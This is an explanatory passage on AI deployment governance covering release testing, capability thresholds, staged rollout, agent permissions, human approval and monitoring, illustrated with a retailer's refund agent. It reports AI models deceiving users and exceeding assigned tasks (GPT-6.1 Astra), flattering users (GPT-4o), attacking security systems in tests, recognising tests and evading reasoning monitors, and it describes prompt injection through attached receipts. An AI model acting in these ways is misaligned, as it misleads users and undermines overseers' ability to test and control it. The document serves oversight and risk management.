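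Above all, the tests must resemble real use. Suppose 2% of customers, or 200 a day, try to cheat the agent with a forged receipt or an invented story, and the test included nobody like them. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the retailer will see 20 serious errors a day, even though the test found none. Testing the agent on 30,000 honest customers would lower the calculated bound on the error rate to 0.01% without preventing any of those errors.

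Companies can make tests more realistic by replaying real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes a method in which researchers take conversations from a recent deployment, remove identifying details, keep the opening of each one and have the new model write the next reply. Because the sample is representative, the range of situations it covers depends largely on how many conversations the company replays. OpenAI acknowledges that the method finds only problems common enough to appear in current traffic. Testers still have to write difficult cases themselves to find rare problems.

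The retailer could test the agent by replaying last year's chats between customers and employees. But customers may write differently to a machine, and fraudsters will try new tricks once they know they are dealing with one. The retailer therefore needs a second test, with its own pass mark, in which staff try to cheat the agent.

### Capability thresholds at OpenAI

Frontier developers test a model for dangerous capabilities, meaning harmful things it could do or help someone do, because they can't assess the risk of biological attacks by counting how many occur. They decide in advance which safeguards each level of capability requires. A capability threshold is the level at which stronger safeguards become compulsory.

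Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI tracks its models' biological and chemical capabilities, their cybersecurity capabilities, and their ability to speed up AI research. Each area has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. OpenAI cannot release a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

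The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote for Californian and EU rules, covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, while the Preparedness Framework is about thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer framework has three tiers. For cyberattacks they are:

| Tier | What the model can do |
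|---|---|
| 1 | Give help equivalent to public resources, or useful technical help with known methods of attack |
| 2 | Remove obstacles that keep small groups from attacking on a large scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| 3 | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |

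Tiers 2 and 3 closely match High and Critical. Before release, OpenAI tests the model against performance levels it set in advance. A low score can help rule out that the model has reached a new tier. Staff also consider other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out the capability, because a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached one. OpenAI treats the result of one round of testing as a minimum estimate of the model's capability, since users may later get more out of the model with better tools. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a new tier because it couldn't rule this out.

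OpenAI then assesses the residual risk and does not release the model if that risk is unacceptable. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI writes a justification that includes foreseeable conditions under which it may no longer hold. The last row of the retailer's record uses the same idea.

Staff use judgement at almost every stage. OpenAI describes the decision on whether a model has reached a threshold as a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. It has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation, such as using a model to influence elections, and most of its tiers for loss of control are exploratory. The biggest gap is that OpenAI has set no level of assurance that safeguards must reach, much as if a retailer promised to make wrong refunds "sufficiently rare" without saying how rare. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, found the framework clearly better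 than its predecessor but, because of this gap, not much of a commitment.

OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* pointed out. It has promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, but the least careful developer could still influence how strict those safeguards are.

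### How OpenAI reviewed Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It spent the next few weeks gathering evidence.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. But the model might have learned about those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. In that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also took control of a computer through a well-defended browser. Working attacks like these are strong evidence of capability because they are hard to dispute.

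The evidence on safeguards is less conclusive. In a set of attempts to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve therefore still got past Astra's own refusals, although separate software also looks for misuse. OpenAI has not published a pass mark for this test. OpenAI also tested whether the models would break rules on their own, by giving them very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The rule of three applies here too, so zero attacks attempted in 100 tests, for example, would be consistent with a true rate of up to 3%.

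On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cybersecurity functions. This limit reduces the risk even if the safeguards work less well than the tests suggest.

It is less clear that OpenAI followed its own rule for development. Under the Preparedness Framework, it should halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a partial stop. After the Hugging Face breach, the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 18 August its largest planned training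 run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after introducing new requirements. "Halt further development" sounds stricter than what OpenAI did, though the company could argue that it had specified the necessary controls by the time each piece of work resumed.

### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 2023, required a matching set of safeguards for any model that reached a capability threshold. If Anthropic could not provide them, it promised to hold back the model or pause training, on its own if necessary. In May 2025, it introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

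Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026. The rewritten policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the strictest safeguards are mostly in the second group. Anthropic now publishes a nonbinding roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models and the measures against them. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping model training while competitors raced ahead. According to the magazine, the company would still delay development if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

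There is a reasonable case for the change. If only the most careful developer pauses, less careful ones may take the lead, and a company that no longer intends to keep a promise should say so openly. But the old promise would have mattered most in a close race, when competitors are most likely to press ahead. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment setting off an alarm.

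The new policy leaves Anthropic to judge how much risk is acceptable, who is leading the race and whether a delay would help. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic considered its safety measures solid enough that it need not slow down. Under the old policy, outsiders could at least compare such a statement with the safeguards Anthropic had promised for each level it had defined. Now they have to assess the reasoning in its risk reports.

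Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that might resist human control. The company also sets a lower alert threshold to give itself time to prepare before a model becomes dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for one level of cyber capability in 2025. Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the critical level, released it, and began preparing safeguards for its successors.

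An early alert is sensible, and ordinary companies could copy it. The retailer could investigate at five serious errors a day instead of waiting for ten. But Google DeepMind decides how far below the critical level to set the alert. The framework also has no numerical standard for the written safety argument that its governance body must approve.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. In one widely shared exchange, it praised a user who said they had stopped taking prescribed medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

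OpenAI published an account of its review on 2 May. The update had done well in the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery, so they had no failing score to support their concern. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable signals from users and later called this the wrong decision.

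The users' approval was weak evidence that the model was safe, because people tend to enjoy flattery. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that this had probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The company was therefore using user approval both to help train the model and to judge it.

In its account, OpenAI did not name the person who approved the release. *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had found the update too eager to validate users, but that OpenAI released it because users who tried it were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day.

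OpenAI then changed its review rules. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression rather than a test score. It also promised to add tests for flattery, to let some users volunteer to try updates early, and to announce even small changes.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

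GPT-6.1 Astra is the best-known case of OpenAI holding back a nearly finished model. The company had planned to release it in October 2026. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that it was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* report that it would not release the model.

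The model had done badly on OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that it showed what the company considered high levels of deception and went beyond its assigned tasks without checking back for instructions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). She also said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). That persistence would have made the model attractive to customers, but it may also have made the model more likely to exceed its instructions.

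GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it tended to behave, and a framework based only on capability thresholds could have missed that. A model can deceive its users without being better at hacking than its predecessor. Six weeks earlier, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had announced that it would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and the decision suggests that it was serious.

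There is less public evidence than for GPT-4o. News coverage included no test scores or pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short. It also did not identify who made the decision. Jain explained the decision publicly, but under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

The reviewers had different evidence for each decision. In 2025 favourable figures outweighed a few people's vague unease. In 2026 the bad results came from formal tests, which are harder to dismiss than unease. OpenAI also had more to lose from a mistake in 2026, because GPT-6.1 Astra was built to act on its own and the Hugging Face breach was recent.

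Shelving the model may also have been easier for OpenAI than it seems. It had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so it already had an excellent product to sell. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical essay, estimated that a model like 6.1 could be trained largely within a week. The announcement also came the day before OpenAI signed the White House accord. This doesn't mean that OpenAI was insincere, but the review process would face a harder test if the company had no good model on sale and a competitor had just released a better one.

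### How reviews fail

Reviewers can get around a pass mark without openly changing it. Suppose the refund agent makes one serious error in 3,000 conversations, by refunding a $900 television that the customer never sent back. Someone points out that the customer might still return it, and the team reclassifies the error as minor, leaving the agent with no serious errors on record. To prevent this, the retailer can write its definition of a serious error into the review record before testing and have someone outside the team grade borderline cases.

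Companies sometimes have good reasons to change a test after seeing results, since the first version may have been faulty, but they should then publish both sets of results. OpenAI (2026) noted in GPT-6 Astra's system card, the public report on the model's capabilities and safety, that it had updated some of the alignment tests, and it added the model's results on the new versions in an appendix. It did so nineteen days after release, when the model was already in use.

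Deadlines do more damage when the company announces the release date before the review is finished. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its catastrophic-risk tests of the original GPT-4o into one week, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model had passed. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A company can avoid some of this pressure by counting the review period from the day the final version is ready. If engineers deliver the refund agent ten days late, the launch moves back ten days and the testers keep their time.

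Some models can recognise a test and behave differently in it, a problem peculiar to AI. OpenAI acknowledges that this has already affected the results of alignment tests. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model wrote that it might be in a test in about 13% of the conversations run by an automated examiner. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with test awareness, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests.

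This makes good results hard to interpret. Astra never attacked the security systems in OpenAI's trap, which could mean it respects restrictions or that it recognised the trap. The critical essay on Astra's system card argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI presented as better alignment may be a warning sign. Reading the model's written reasoning could help settle such questions, but eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* noted that OpenAI admitted Astra had become better at controlling what appears there and could sometimes evade monitors under adversarial conditions.

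Replayed conversations help because models have more trouble telling them from real use. In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* described combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The company acknowledged that each method has its own blind spots. A deployer cannot do all of this, but it can remove obvious signs of a test, such as customers named Test User or orders that all cost exactly $100.

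Small updates can avoid a full review. The 2025 update to GPT-4o did not make the model noticeably better at anything dangerous, so a rule that required a new review only after a jump in capability would probably not have applied. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework provides for lighter tests when the company releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed. These tests can show that the model needs more safeguards, but they are optional, and OpenAI decides how extensive they should be.

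The retailer faces the same choice whenever somebody edits the agent's instructions. Running the full test for every changed sentence would be slow, and employees would soon stop reporting changes. A short test of 300 conversations is faster and can catch a disastrous change, but it cannot replace the original evidence. Even if it finds no serious errors, the true rate could still be 1%, or 100 serious errors a day at the full volume of 10,000 conversations. The retailer can instead start the new version on only 300 conversations a day and run the full test before widening access. At the same error rate, that would mean about three serious errors a day.

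## Limiting what a system may do once it is in use

A release review relies on tests, but real customers soon do things that no tester thought of. While the second retailer learns how its refund agent behaves in practice, it can limit the damage by giving the agent few customers at first and by restricting what the agent can do.

### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a company gives a system to a small share of users or tasks first, and widens access as evidence comes in. The company should write the plan before the first stage starts, because a team that has just had three good days will want to skip the rest. The plan for the refund agent could look like this:

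| Stage | Who uses the agent | Shortest length | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employees, for their own orders | One week | The team has repaired every serious fault, and the switch that stops refunds works. |
| 2 | 5% of customers (500 conversations a day) | Three days | No serious error in 1,500 conversations, or only one in 2,500. |
| 3 | 20% of customers (2,000 conversations a day) | Five days | At most seven serious errors in 10,000 conversations. |
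| 4 | All customers | Until the approval expires | |

Employees go first because they can describe a fault precisely and are likely to forgive it. But few of them will try to cheat their own employer, so their experience is poor evidence of the error rate. For the second stage, the retailer picks customers at random. If it chose easy cases instead, such as small orders from people who had never complained, the results would not apply to everyone else.

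Suppose the agent's true rate of serious errors is 0.2%. At full volume, it would make 20 serious errors a day, which would cost $30,000 and outweigh the $20,000 saving. Three days at 5% of traffic would cover 1,500 conversations and have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one serious error (1 − 0.998^1,500). The retailer would expect about three errors in those three days, costing $4,500, compared with about 60 errors and $90,000 at full volume.

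This works only if somebody notices the errors. If staff notice half of them, the chance of seeing at least one in three days falls to 78%, and the retailer needs six days to get back to 95%. If they notice one in ten, the chance in three days is 26%. Refund errors are easy to miss, since a customer who receives $900 by mistake may not mention it. Some also take time to appear. If customers have 14 days to send goods back, a refund for a television the customer never sends back looks normal until that period ends. The retailer has to wait until then and compare refunds with the warehouse's records before it counts a conversation as free of errors, so three days of traffic can take more than two weeks to judge.

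As in the release test, a rule that allows no errors would often hold back a good agent. If the second stage instead continues for two more days after a first error, the chance of failing an agent that makes one serious error in 10,000 conversations falls from about 14% to about 2%. But the chance of passing an agent with an error rate of 0.2% rises from 5% to 7%.

Three days without an error are still consistent with an error rate of nearly 0.2%, well above the break-even point, so they are not enough to establish that the agent is worth having. The third stage is therefore larger. An agent at the break-even point would make about 13 errors in 10,000 conversations and have less than a 5% chance of making seven or fewer.

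Even a small percentage of a large developer's users can be millions of people. If OpenAI had first given its flattering update to GPT-4o to 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 25 million people would have received it. A developer worried about severe misuse also has to choose first users it trusts, rather than a random sample, because a single attacker among them could cause severe harm. OpenAI did this when it first gave Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

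Anthropic changed how people supervise Claude Code, its agent for writing software, in stages. In "auto mode", software checks each action the agent proposes, so the user doesn't have to approve it. Anthropic announced a research preview for customers on one plan, with others to follow within days (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). Months later, it made auto mode the default for individual subscribers and small teams from 14 August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Large customers still had to switch it on, which gave their administrators time to review the change. Anthropic published test results with the August announcement, but no pass marks, so outsiders can't tell what result would have stopped the wider release.

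### Permissions for agents

Once every customer can use the refund agent, its permissions are the main limit on the harm it can do. The retailer should start by giving the agent its own account, which no person or other program uses. If the agent shared an account with the stock-ordering tool, the logs would not show which of them had paid a supplier, and staff could not block one without blocking the other. If it used an employee's account, it could do everything that the employee can.

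The account should have only the access the task needs. The refund agent has to read the orders of the customer it is talking to, but not search the whole database. If it can read only those orders, a fault can expose only that customer's details, and only to that customer.

| Action | Permission |
|---|---|
| Look up the current customer's orders | The agent acts alone. |
| Refund up to $200 to the original card, once the warehouse has scanned the returned parcel | The agent acts alone. |
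| Refund more than $200, or refund before the parcel arrives | An employee approves first. |
| Read another customer's orders, pay a different card, or change its own limits | The agent's account cannot do this. |

The payment software has to enforce these rules. If they exist only in the agent's written instructions, a customer may be able to get the agent to ignore them, or hide a new instruction in an attached receipt (prompt injection). Even if the model follows the hidden instruction, the payment software will still reject a $900 refund that no employee has approved.

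The retailer also needs limits on total refunds, since a thousand wrong refunds of $50 cost more than one of $900. Suppose the agent normally pays out $80,000 a day, and the retailer caps refunds at $10,000 an hour. A fault that starts at midnight can then cost up to $80,000 if nobody notices it until 8 a.m. Few customers ask for refunds at night, so a night-time cap of $1,000 an hour would reduce that loss to $8,000 and inconvenience few people.

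AI systems also need limits while they are being tested. Engineers should test a new version on a copy of the payment system, with invented customers and no password to the real one. The Hugging Face breach showed that calling something a test offers little protection if the system can reach the outside world.

Some actions are hard to undo only because of how the company has set them up. If the retailer holds each refund for 24 hours before sending the money, staff can cancel a wrong one the next morning. Customers would wait a day longer, so the retailer might hold only refunds above $50. It can't take back a leaked address, so it should limit the system's access to addresses.

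### Guidance from Singapore and Microsoft

On 22 January 2026, Singapore published the first government framework written specifically for AI agents. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, lists its four parts: assessing and limiting the risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, using technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. The framework covers agents that a company buys as well as those it builds. Following it is voluntary, but a company remains legally accountable for what its agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) records that Singapore had revised the framework by 20 May.

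In October, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that companies should limit AI agents by treating models as they treat employees with access to important systems. Such employees can do harm without malice, by making a mistake or coming under an attacker's control. Companies already know how to manage this risk with separate identities, limited privileges and logs.

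Nadella's central claim is that a company must "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". The developer supplies the model, and the company using it decides what the model may access and do, enforcing those limits through controls outside the model. He warns that having one model check another may create "nested black boxes", in which nobody understands the checker any better than the system it checks. He also wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model mid-task.

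After Nadella repeated the argument in Sydney in November, business adviser Mark Neely wrote in *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (2026) that a brilliant analyst doesn't get signing rights on the company's treasury account. Likewise, being able to do a task doesn't give an AI model permission to do it.

The comparison with employees has limits. Fear of dismissal or prison deters a dishonest employee but not a model. A single model may also run as thousands of copies that share the same weakness, which is more like having the same person at every desk. Both differences are reasons to give an agent tighter limits than a person in the same job. Microsoft sells software for managing agents' identities and permissions, so it would profit if companies took Nadella's advice. The advice is still sound, and much of it predates today's AI. Nadella traces the idea that a program must not be able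 to tamper with its own permissions to the 1970s.

Microsoft is also trying to build limits into its own models. In September 2026 it opened a public consultation on Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft of rules for the models it trains itself. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft is 37 pages long and that Microsoft intends it to guide development from 2027. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that it bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. THE Journal added that a model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules, and that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

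Such a rule would address one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. But a developer can only train a model to follow the rule and then test whether it does. If the training fails, a spending cap in the payment software still works. Deployers should therefore set permissions as if the model might misbehave, and treat its good behaviour as extra protection.

### Whether human approval makes a system safe

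Many companies first respond to a worrying AI agent by having a person approve its actions. Experiments suggest this is less safe than it sounds, even though it seems to combine the machine's speed with human judgement.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues at MIT combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone, with a standardised difference of −0.23 for the latter comparison, which is usually considered small. Combining them tended to improve results when the person was the stronger of the two and to worsen them when the AI was.

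The AI systems in the meta-analysis were much weaker than today's, and few of its experiments resembled an employee approving an agent's payments. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of human approval, which is mainly meant to stop rare disasters. The meta-analysis is better evidence against the assumption that adding a person always helps than against requiring approval.

A more direct problem is that people trust a system that is usually right. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, stressed human accountability in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and the framework itself treats this excessive trust, known as automation bias, as a growing danger with agents. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested for this bias in 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice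 from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, and the others about 85%. The study was small and used written cases rather than real patients. Still, the doctors who were given errors got bad advice on half their cases, so they had more reason to become suspicious than an employee who sees one bad refund in a thousand.

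The most relevant evidence on agents comes from Anthropic. By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before it changed a file or ran a command, and Anthropic found that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research firm, did coding work in a test environment. It told them that it was evaluating them but not on what. In each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect.

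Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers had less to lose than a developer working on a company's real code, so the figure for careful professionals may well be higher. Anthropic also had a reason to publish a low figure, since it was about to replace these requests with automatic checks. But even if real developers caught four times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss nearly half. A company can't rely on approval alone if it asks people to approve actions all day.

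Users also bypass permission requests when they can. About a quarter of interactive sessions with Claude Code started with permission checks switched off, and 43% of users of its command-line version had written rules that allowed almost any command. A manager who believes that a person approves everything the agent does may therefore be wrong.

### Letting software do the checking

In the same experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers had caught six of the 116 that it let through, so using both checks would have stopped 943, hardly more than auto mode alone.

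These commands were clearly dangerous, so software built to recognise danger should be good at catching them. It might do worse with a refund that looks ordinary but goes to the wrong person. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI safety, insert attacks into records of real coding work. The checks missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved the checks. Apollo kept some of the attacks secret from Anthropic, so the improvement did not come only from fitting the checks to known attacks.

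Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with human approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is harder to interpret because users chose the mode and may have chosen human approval for riskier work. It also leaves out every session that was not flagged, and another model graded the harm.

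Auto mode is close to the arrangement that Nadella warned about, with one piece of AI checking another. It is safer when both are subject to fixed limits, and Anthropic has added some. The checking software is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve each action again. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

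Checks on the refund agent can be divided in a similar way. Software can check every refund against fixed rules, such as whether the parcel has arrived, and employees can review the few that need judgement.

### Making approval work better

The simplest improvement is to ask for approval less often. Suppose the refund agent issues 2,000 refunds a day, and two employees have seven hours each to approve them. They have about 25 seconds for each refund. If they approve only refunds above $200, and there are 100 of those a day, they have more than eight minutes for each one, which is enough time to open the order, look for the parcel in the warehouse records and read what the customer wrote. However, approving large refunds will not prevent a leak of customers' details or catch a large number of small wrong payments.

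People also seem to examine a whole plan more closely than a single step. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may often have done so because they preferred a different approach rather than because they had found a danger, but either way they were reading the plans. For the refund agent, an employee could review examples of what the agent would do under a new rule on damaged goods, approve the rule once, and leave the individual refunds to the software.

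Rejecting an agent's request should take no more work than approving it. In 2025 Jacob Beck and colleagues ran an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. Those who had to correct each error they reported accepted more wrong suggestions than the others. An employee who must fill in a form to refuse a refund is likewise tempted to approve it. Participants who were sceptical of AI also caught more errors than enthusiasts, so the team most excited about an agent is a poor choice to approve its actions.

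The company can also plant errors, because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Airports deal with this by adding pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many weapons they miss.

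The retailer could add two fake bad refunds a day to the 100 refunds that employees review, and have the payment software cancel any fake ones they approve. Suppose that over a month employees catch 60% of the fake bad refunds and also reject 12 real ones. If the real ones are about as hard to spot, there were about 20 in total, and employees approved about eight of them. The retailer should tell employees that it adds fake refunds. The results should not affect anyone's pay, or employees will reject good refunds to be safe.

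### Amazon's extra reviews

Amazon kept using AI tools but tightened its reviews after outages in which the tools may have played a part. The company and the *Financial Times* disagree about how much the tools contributed and which reviews Amazon added.

In December 2025, an outage in one of the 39 regions of Amazon's cloud business affected a tool that customers use to track their spending. A newspaper reported in February that engineers using Amazon's own AI coding tools had caused this outage and another. According to The Stack, a senior employee said engineers had let an AI agent fix a problem "without intervention". Amazon blamed a wrongly configured role (a set of permissions) and said that any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It called the report of a second outage entirely false, but confirmed that it had since made peer review compulsory for access to live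 systems. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reported that internal users of Kiro, one of Amazon's coding agents, had not always had the agent's code reviewed.

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in a week, including one in which customers could not check out or see prices for six hours. The *Financial Times* reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's technology, had told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied this. Amazon said that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and that only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

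Internal documents suggest that Amazon added some checks. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. An early version of one document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in the incidents, but someone deleted the reference before staff met to discuss the incidents. NDTV, citing *Business Insider*, described a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers had to document each change to 335 critical systems and get two reviews.

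The denial and the documents may both be accurate. A rule that every change to a critical system needs two reviews is not specific to AI, but it covers changes that AI helped to write. One advantage of such a rule is that nobody has to decide how much AI help would make it apply. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, the cloud engineer and commentator Corey Quinn (2026) criticized Amazon's rebuttals, saying the company had moved from "informing" to "coping".

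Amazon kept its AI coding tools, according to PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code*. Amazon has not published figures showing whether the extra reviews reduced outages. Two reviewers who examine a complete change probably catch more problems than a user who clicks through hundreds of requests, but they can also become careless, especially if AI gives them more code to read.

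By Amazon's own account, access limits were inadequate both times. In December a role had broader permissions than it should have, and in March the company's systems let one engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. A second reviewer might have caught either mistake, but tighter permissions would have reduced the damage even if the reviewer had missed it.

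## Monitoring, handling incidents and suspending a system

Even a system with tight permissions can get worse after release. Customers find new ways to trick it, the developer changes the model, and employees edit the instructions. The second retailer's refund agent now handles all 10,000 conversations a day, so someone has to notice when its errors increase and be ready to stop it.

### What to measure

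The retailer could track five things, each of which can mislead it in a different way.

| Measure | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors | The agent refunds a television that the customer never sent back. | Staff can count only the errors they find. |
| Overrides | An employee refuses a refund that the agent proposed. | Overrides also fall when employees stop reading the proposals. |
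| Complaints | A customer writes that the agent refused a valid refund. | Customers who receive too much money rarely complain. |
| Unusual actions | The agent issues 40 refunds in a minute, or tries to open another customer's order. | Some have an innocent cause, such as a product recall. |
| Near misses | The payment software blocks a second refund for the same order. | Staff may be pleased that the block worked and not ask why the agent tried. |

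Near misses are useful because they give a warning before anyone loses money. If the payment software blocked three duplicate refunds last week and 30 this week, something has changed, and the software may not block the next fault. But people tend to treat near misses as successes. In experiments Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published in 2008, participants judged a manager whose space mission had escaped failure by luck much more like a successful manager than a failed one.

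### Which conversations to check

Employees can't read every conversation, because 10,000 a day at three minutes each would take 500 hours, the work of about 70 people. Software can check every refund against fixed rules, but employees have to read a sample of conversations to find errors that take judgement to spot, such as a refusal of a valid claim. Reading 5% of conversations takes 25 hours a day, the work of about four people.

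Those 500 conversations should be a random sample, because only a random sample shows how common errors are. Employees should also check cases where they expect errors, such as large refunds and customers with several recent claims. These targeted checks find more errors per hour, but the retailer has to count them separately. Otherwise, the agent would seem to do worse in weeks when employees did more targeted checks.

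### Setting a trigger in advance

A trigger is a measured value at which the company takes a particular action, such as switching off refunds after a certain number of serious errors in a day. The retailer should choose both the number and the action before the agent goes live, because a manager with a long queue of customers will be inclined to blame a bad day on bad luck. The manager may be right, since error counts vary by chance, but the retailer can work out beforehand how much they are likely to vary.

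The release review accepted a serious error rate of up to 0.1%, or 10 errors a day. Even if the agent never changes, some days will bring 6 errors and others 14. Statisticians use the Poisson model for this kind of variation, in which many independent events each have a small chance of happening. If the average is 10 a day, the chance of exactly k errors in a day is

e^(−10) × 10^k / k!

The chance of 20 or more errors is 1 minus the sum of these chances for k from 0 to 19, or 0.345%. A trigger at 20 would therefore give a false alarm about once every 290 days. If the true rate doubles to 20 a day, the chance of reaching the trigger on any one day is 53%, so the retailer catches the change in about two days on average (1/0.53).

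| Trigger (serious errors in a day) | False alarm about once in | Average time to catch a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 days | 1.1 days |
| 20 | 290 days | 1.9 days |
| 25 | 58 years | 6.4 days |

With a trigger at 15, staff would soon learn to ignore the alarm. A trigger at 25 is too slow, because each day of delay costs the retailer $10,000 when the agent is making 20 serious errors a day. A false alarm that stops the agent for a whole day costs $20,000 in lost savings, which the retailer can easily afford once every 290 days.

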